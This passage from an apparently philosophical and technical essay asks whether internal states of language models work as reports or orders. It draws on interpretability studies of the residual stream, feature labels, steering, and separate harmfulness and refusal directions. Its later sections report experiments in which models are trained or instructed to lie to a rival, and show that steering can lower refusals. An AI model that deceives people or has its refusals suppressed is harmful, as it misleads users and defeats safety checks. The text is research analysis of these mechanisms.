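Functional content also needs a baseline without signals. In a network, researchers can remove a component, or replace its output with its average, and measure how much the loss rises. But training has not prepared the remaining parts to work without that component. In the lantern game with three routes, Revere's baseline was 4, from always using the sea defense. If we took the lanterns away and he raised the land defense out of habit, his average would be 3.67. With that as the baseline, one lantern would mean "land or river" instead of "by land". To find the right baseline, we would have to retrain the receiver without the message.

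A layer or other component also fails Cao's test of competence, because it can't gain anything by itself. It affects the loss only through the whole network's output. By her standard, only the whole network could be a receiver, and its internal states would at best have a minimal kind of meaning.

### The residual stream as a channel

The best candidates for internal signals are in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token's position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output back in.

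In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. They found that attention heads, which move information between positions, can work in pairs through this channel. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and each word is one token. At "Lovelace", an early head adds a record that the previous word was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer finds the position with that record and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word.

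This looks a lot like a sender and a receiver. The record could have the indicative meaning "the word before this one was Ada" or the imperative meaning "copy this word after Ada", so it is as ambiguous as the signals in Lewis's game.

In some ways, a transformer fits the sender-receiver model better than a brain does. The residual stream is passive, changing only when a layer adds to it, and it has separate steps for writing and reading. Godfrey-Smith describes a dispute over whether the brain's memory has such steps, in which many neuroscientists hold that memory traces affect later behavior without anything reading them. But all the layers of a transformer add to the same list of numbers, so messages don't have separate channels. To find the messages, researchers have to decide how to divide the list into parts.

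### A message with many readers

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for messages that many parts of a model can use. They mainly studied the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialized processes that run mostly in isolation. On this theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to these processes.

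Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for each token in the model's vocabulary. It measures how a small change in the stream at one layer would affect the final layer, then averages over positions and a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t)

Here h is the residual stream, t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Applying J and then the model's usual output step shows which words the stream's current contents tend to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from the word's role in one particular text. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few of these directions the "J-space".

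Researchers tested whether the J-space controls what the model reports. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

They then split the model's full representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5% of trials, and in none when they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

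In another experiment, they told the model that it might have an implanted thought and asked what the thought was. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model was processing the user's message, the model reported lightning at the right point in its answer but didn't mention it earlier. The direction was therefore not just an order to say "lightning" as soon as possible.

The contents of the J-space also depend on the task. When the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange". When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

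In another test, the model read the same passage and then either continued it or said when its events took place. The word "past" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked about time, even though the model also used the past tense when it continued the passage. The model can evidently use some information without putting it in the J-space.

The evidence most relevant to Zollman's test is that the model can use the same J-space content for different purposes. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

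They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new J-space contents largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that its reports and its other behavior depend on some of the same messages.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found a complete copy of the brain's workspace. The broadcast happens in a single pass through the layers, without the feedback loops that global workspace theory describes in brains. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention that the research was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Zollman's test requires only that several readers use one message, so it doesn't depend on whether Claude is conscious.

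Suppose the country is equally likely to be France, Germany, Japan or South Korea, and the question is equally likely to be about its capital, currency or continent. A message that names the country carries all 2 bits of information about the country. If we don't know the question, "France" could lead to "Paris", "euro" or "Europe", so the message carries only 1.5 of the 3.08 bits about the answer. The message is an assertion by Zollman's criterion. It is also indicative by Martínez and Barlassina's principle, because it carries more bits about the country than about the answer.

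Zollman's test requires different receivers to get the same signal. With lanterns and bells, whether they did depended on how we labeled the signals. In a transformer, all the readers do use the same residual stream, but each uses its own combination of the numbers in it. What the lens shows as "France" could therefore be three private messages, one for each kind of question.

Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space directions connect with more of the model's weights than other directions do, which is some evidence that they are shared. A more direct test would be to look for a smaller part of the "France" message that changes the answer about the capital but not the other two answers.

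### Where to draw the boundaries

Even if the readers do share one message, its classification depends on which parts of the network we count as the receiver. Suppose three parts of the network work out the capital, currency and continent at the same time, and a final step outputs whichever answer the question calls for:

| Signal | Receiver | Bits about the country | Bits about what the receiver does | Verdict by Zollman's criterion |
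|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | the part that finds capitals | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | neither |
| "France" | one of the three parts, chosen at random | 2 of 2 | 1.5 of 3.08 | report |
| "France" | all three parts together | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | neither |
| the chosen answer, such as "Europe" | the final step | 1.5 of 2 | 3.08 of 3.08 | order |

The chosen answer is a different signal from "France" and comes later in the chain, like the bell that Revere rang after seeing the lanterns, so its different verdict isn't surprising. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' results, in which the lens usually shows the next token in the last few layers, even if it showed something more abstract in earlier layers. But the other three rows concern the same message at the same moment and differ only in how we group the parts that use it.

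Artiga's reply about brains suggests how to choose between these groupings. If removing some components makes the model fail only at questions about capitals, we have reason to count those components as a separate reader. If no removal has such a specific effect, there may be a single reader that also responds to the question. The message would still be a report, because the reader's answer would vary with the question. The indicative reading of "France" therefore requires us to count the different answers as different acts, but it doesn't require three separate readers.

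We can't tell from training which grouping is right. The loss scores the whole network and gradient descent adjusts each weight individually, so neither identifies a unit in between, such as a head, a layer or a group of layers. Planer and Godfrey-Smith also warn that people see senders and receivers very readily because we are so used to words, maps and other public signs. If dividing a network a certain way produces messages we can easily put into words, that alone is weak evidence that the network works that way.

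## Whether network features describe inputs or drive outputs

Researchers usually describe a network's internal states one feature at a time. A feature is a single unit, or a direction in the network's activations, that they treat as one variable. Many features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large set.

We can label a feature by the inputs that activate it or by how the output changes when we steer it, which means raising its activation. An input label resembles the state that goes with a signal, and an output label resembles the act. If a feature had only an input label, it might seem to be a pure report, and if it had only an output label, it might seem to be a pure order.

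### Two labels for one feature

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Increasing its activation makes the model write about war. We need both the input and the output description to guess that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

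They compared three ways of labeling features automatically. MaxAct collects the texts that activate a feature most. VocabProj applies the model's final output step to the feature's direction and lists the words the feature most promotes or suppresses. TokenChange increases the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and lists the words whose scores change most. A language model then turns the texts or words into a short description.

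To test a description against inputs, they had another model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. To test it against outputs, they generated text while steering the feature and each of two random ones, then asked a model which of the three sets of text matched the description; random guessing would be right a third of the time.

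For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MaxAct descriptions passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. VocabProj and TokenChange generally did better than MaxAct on the output test. Combining all three methods usually worked best, but only about 66% of the combined descriptions passed the output test for residual stream features, and 45–50% for features in the layers that write to the residual stream.

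Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. The descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input one, and for another 23%, the two fitted together as in the war example. They included only descriptions that passed both tests, so we can't tell how often the two descriptions agree for features in general.

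The output labels also helped find inputs for "dead" features, which had no known activating text. Prompts based on these labels activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, and a single listed word was often enough. Features that promote the words that activate them resemble the neutral signals in Lewis's game.

### High scores on both sides are rare

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turn the two kinds of label into scores. They list the 20 words that a feature's direction most promotes, as VocabProj does. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that are on this list. The output score measures how much more probable a listed word becomes after the neutral prompt "In my experience," when they steer the feature.

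They scored 100 features from each layer of two sizes of Gemma-2, an open model from Google. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between. Very few features scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost 0. When Arad and colleagues greatly increased its activation, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Increasing its activation made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

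The first feature looks like a report about the input that later layers use to predict the next word. The second looks like an order to say "hair". However, the scores are a poor measure of this difference because both depend on the same list of words. A feature that activated on "France" and promoted "Paris" would have an input score of 0, even though it responded reliably to its input. The "primary" feature has an output score close to 0, even though raising it has an obvious effect. Since language models predict the next word, we should expect many features to promote different words from the ones that activate them.

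The output score is still useful for steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with scores of at least 0.9, the average number of listed words in each short continuation rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4.

### Detecting a concept and steering toward it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering separately on 500 concepts. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the model's response includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models:

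| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| autoencoder feature chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Here, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

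Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on the larger model, using only features with output scores of at least 0.1. The features scored 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in the other, compared with AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement. Without the output-score filter, their features scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2.

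Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that autoencoder features can steer models almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, if researchers use labeled examples to select and name the features. So the choice of features partly explains the poor steering in AxBench. However, a feature that reliably detects a concept may still not be effective for steering.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model questions about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe perfectly separated the two kinds of question from layer 5 onward. Yet when they steered the model with the difference between the average activations for invented and real places, it refused less often and made up more answers. A direction that promotes typical refusal openings controlled refusals better.

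That refusal direction was about 83° from one of the directions that detected invented places. Two of the detecting directions were also about 83° apart, so the angle doesn't prove that detection and control are separate. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle doesn't predict whether a behavior can be steered. They also found a direction that both detected and controlled whether the model put code fences around its output, so one direction can do both.

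### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The best-known example of separate directions for a judgment and a response concerns harmful requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines three chat models at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn.

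Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues looked at cases where the model accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. In these cases, activations at the end of the request mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the full prompt mostly grouped by whether the model would refuse.

They then calculated a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second, and added each to the activations for harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. A model might refuse because it treats the request as harmful or because something pushes it directly toward refusing, so these results alone don't distinguish the directions' roles.

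To separate these explanations, Zhao and colleagues asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table summarizes what happened with harmless requests:

| Direction added | Model gets the request | Model has to judge the request |
|---|---|---|
| none | usually complies | answers "No" |
| harmfulness | refuses more often | shifts toward "Certainly" |
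| refusal | refuses more often | generally still answers "No" |

Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model answer "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore changes the model's judgment, and the response then depends on the task. This direction resembles a report under Zollman's test, with the two tasks in place of the two captains. The refusal direction is more like an order because it leads to a negative response in both tasks.

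This is good causal evidence that the directions have different effects, but the task always paired harm with "Certainly". The refusal direction may promote the word "No" rather than refusal, since "No" was an ordinary answer to the question. A fuller test would also tell the model to answer "No" if the request could cause harm and "Certainly" otherwise.

Later work suggests that the result applies to some other models but not all. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. In a comparison of four models, refusal depended on harmfulness in two and on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

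### Why driving an output isn't commanding

Even if we set aside whether parts of a network are senders, labeling a feature by the output it promotes doesn't show that its content is imperative. A language model reports facts by producing words, so raising a feature that represents the fact that the answer is Paris should make the word "Paris" more likely. A feature that meant "say 'Paris'" would fit the same label.

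We could distinguish these readings by asking for only the first letter of the answer. A feature that represented the answer should then promote "P", while a feature that only drove the word would still promote "Paris".

Labeling a feature by its inputs doesn't show that it describes them either, because orders also have causes, as a captain's order to abandon ship does. Suppose a feature activates when a user asks for an answer in French, and later layers respond to it by making the model answer in French. Its input label is "requests for French", but its role is closer to passing on an order.

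Some features have effects that neither kind of label captures. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes features that change which earlier words a model attends to, without matching any recognizable word in the input or output. "Look for the subject of this sentence" might be a better label for such a feature than any list of words.

### Crossing a fact with an instruction

A better test would make the fact and the answer vary independently. Suppose we show a model statements, half of them true and half false. For half of each kind, we tell it to say yes if the statement is true, and for the rest, to say yes if it is false. A model that follows the instructions says yes to half the true statements and half the false ones. Knowing the fact therefore leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer:

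I(fact; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | fact) = 1 − 1 = 0

The table shows how three possible features would behave:

| Statement | Instruction | Correct answer | Follows the fact | Follows the answer | Active only for "true" and "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes if true | yes | on | on | on |
| true | yes if false | no | on | off | off |
| false | yes if true | no | off | off | off |
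| false | yes if false | yes | off | on | off |
| | | *Bits about the fact* | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| | | *Bits about the answer* | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |

If we only ever told the model to say yes to true statements, we would see just the first and third rows, and all three features would look the same. With all four combinations, no on-or-off feature can fully follow both the fact and the answer. Because these are independent, the information that a feature X carries about them has to share the feature's own entropy:

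I(X; fact) + I(X; answer) ≤ H(X)

An on-or-off feature has at most 1 bit of entropy, so it can't carry 1 bit each about the network's input and output, as m1 does about the state and the act in the basic game.

The feature in the last column gives a mixed result. It carries some information about both the fact and the answer because it responds to only one combination, a true statement that calls for a yes. A direction that adds a signal for the fact to a signal for the answer could also give a mixed result. We can tell the two apart by their average activation in each row. The single-combination feature would be high in one row and low in the other three, while the summed direction would be highest in the first row, lowest in the third and intermediate in the others. Researchers should try to split a summed direction in two.

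A feature could also track the fact in early layers and the answer in later ones, so each layer needs its own test. A mixed result in any of these cases would not by itself show that the feature both describes and directs in Millikan's sense.

The closest published experiment is in Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). A prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial.

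On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. Jayabahu tested such probes on rival trials in a Gemma model that had learned to deceive rivals every time. At the final layer, the probes ranked the trials almost exactly backward, with an average score of 0.006 for detecting the true bit, so they seemed to be detecting the required answer. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, which shows that the true bit was still recoverable.

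In several models, a probe trained on ally trials tracked the true bit in earlier layers but the required answer in later ones. This resembles the change across layers in Arad and colleagues' scores, and fits Martínez and Barlassina's expectation that states nearer to behavior will be more imperative. The pattern was absent in two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probes may have been detecting a stored copy of the input rather than a judgment about what was true.

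Researchers also need to keep the two instructions similar. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that asking a model whether a statement is correct, instead of only showing it the statement, changes the directions that truth probes learn. Both instructions in the crossed test require the model to judge the statement, which should reduce this effect.

The test can't remove every ambiguity. A feature that varies with the answer might mean "say yes" or "yes is the correct answer". It also carries 1 bit about whether the statement meets the condition in the instruction, which we could count as a state.

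### Why interventions are still needed

A probe can find information that the model never uses, like the entries in the lookout's logbook. To find out whether a feature matters, we have to change it while keeping the statement and instruction fixed. Suppose the statement is false and we switch the feature from off to on, or, for a feature that follows the answer, that the correct answer is no:

| What the feature does | Instruction is "yes if true" | Instruction is "yes if false" |
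|---|---|---|
| represents the fact for later layers | no changes to yes | yes changes to no |
| drives the answer | no changes to yes | no changes to yes |
| has no effect | no change | no change |

An intervention tested under only one instruction may not show whether it changed the model's representation of the instruction or its choice of answer. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, told a model to lie in response to true-false questions, then made it answer honestly by intervening on 46 attention heads. This shows that the heads affect lying, but not which of the two the intervention changed. If it removed the model's representation of the instruction to lie, it should have little effect on a model that is already answering honestly. If it pushed the model toward a particular answer, it should do so under both instructions.

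An intervention can also fail for reasons unrelated to the feature's role. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small artificial network in which pushing a feature in the wrong direction had a measured effect of exactly zero because the output step cut off the result. A very strong push can instead produce an effect unrelated to the feature's role, as when the model repeated "school". Researchers should therefore try several strengths in both directions and compare the results with those of random directions before concluding that a feature has no effect or drives a particular answer.
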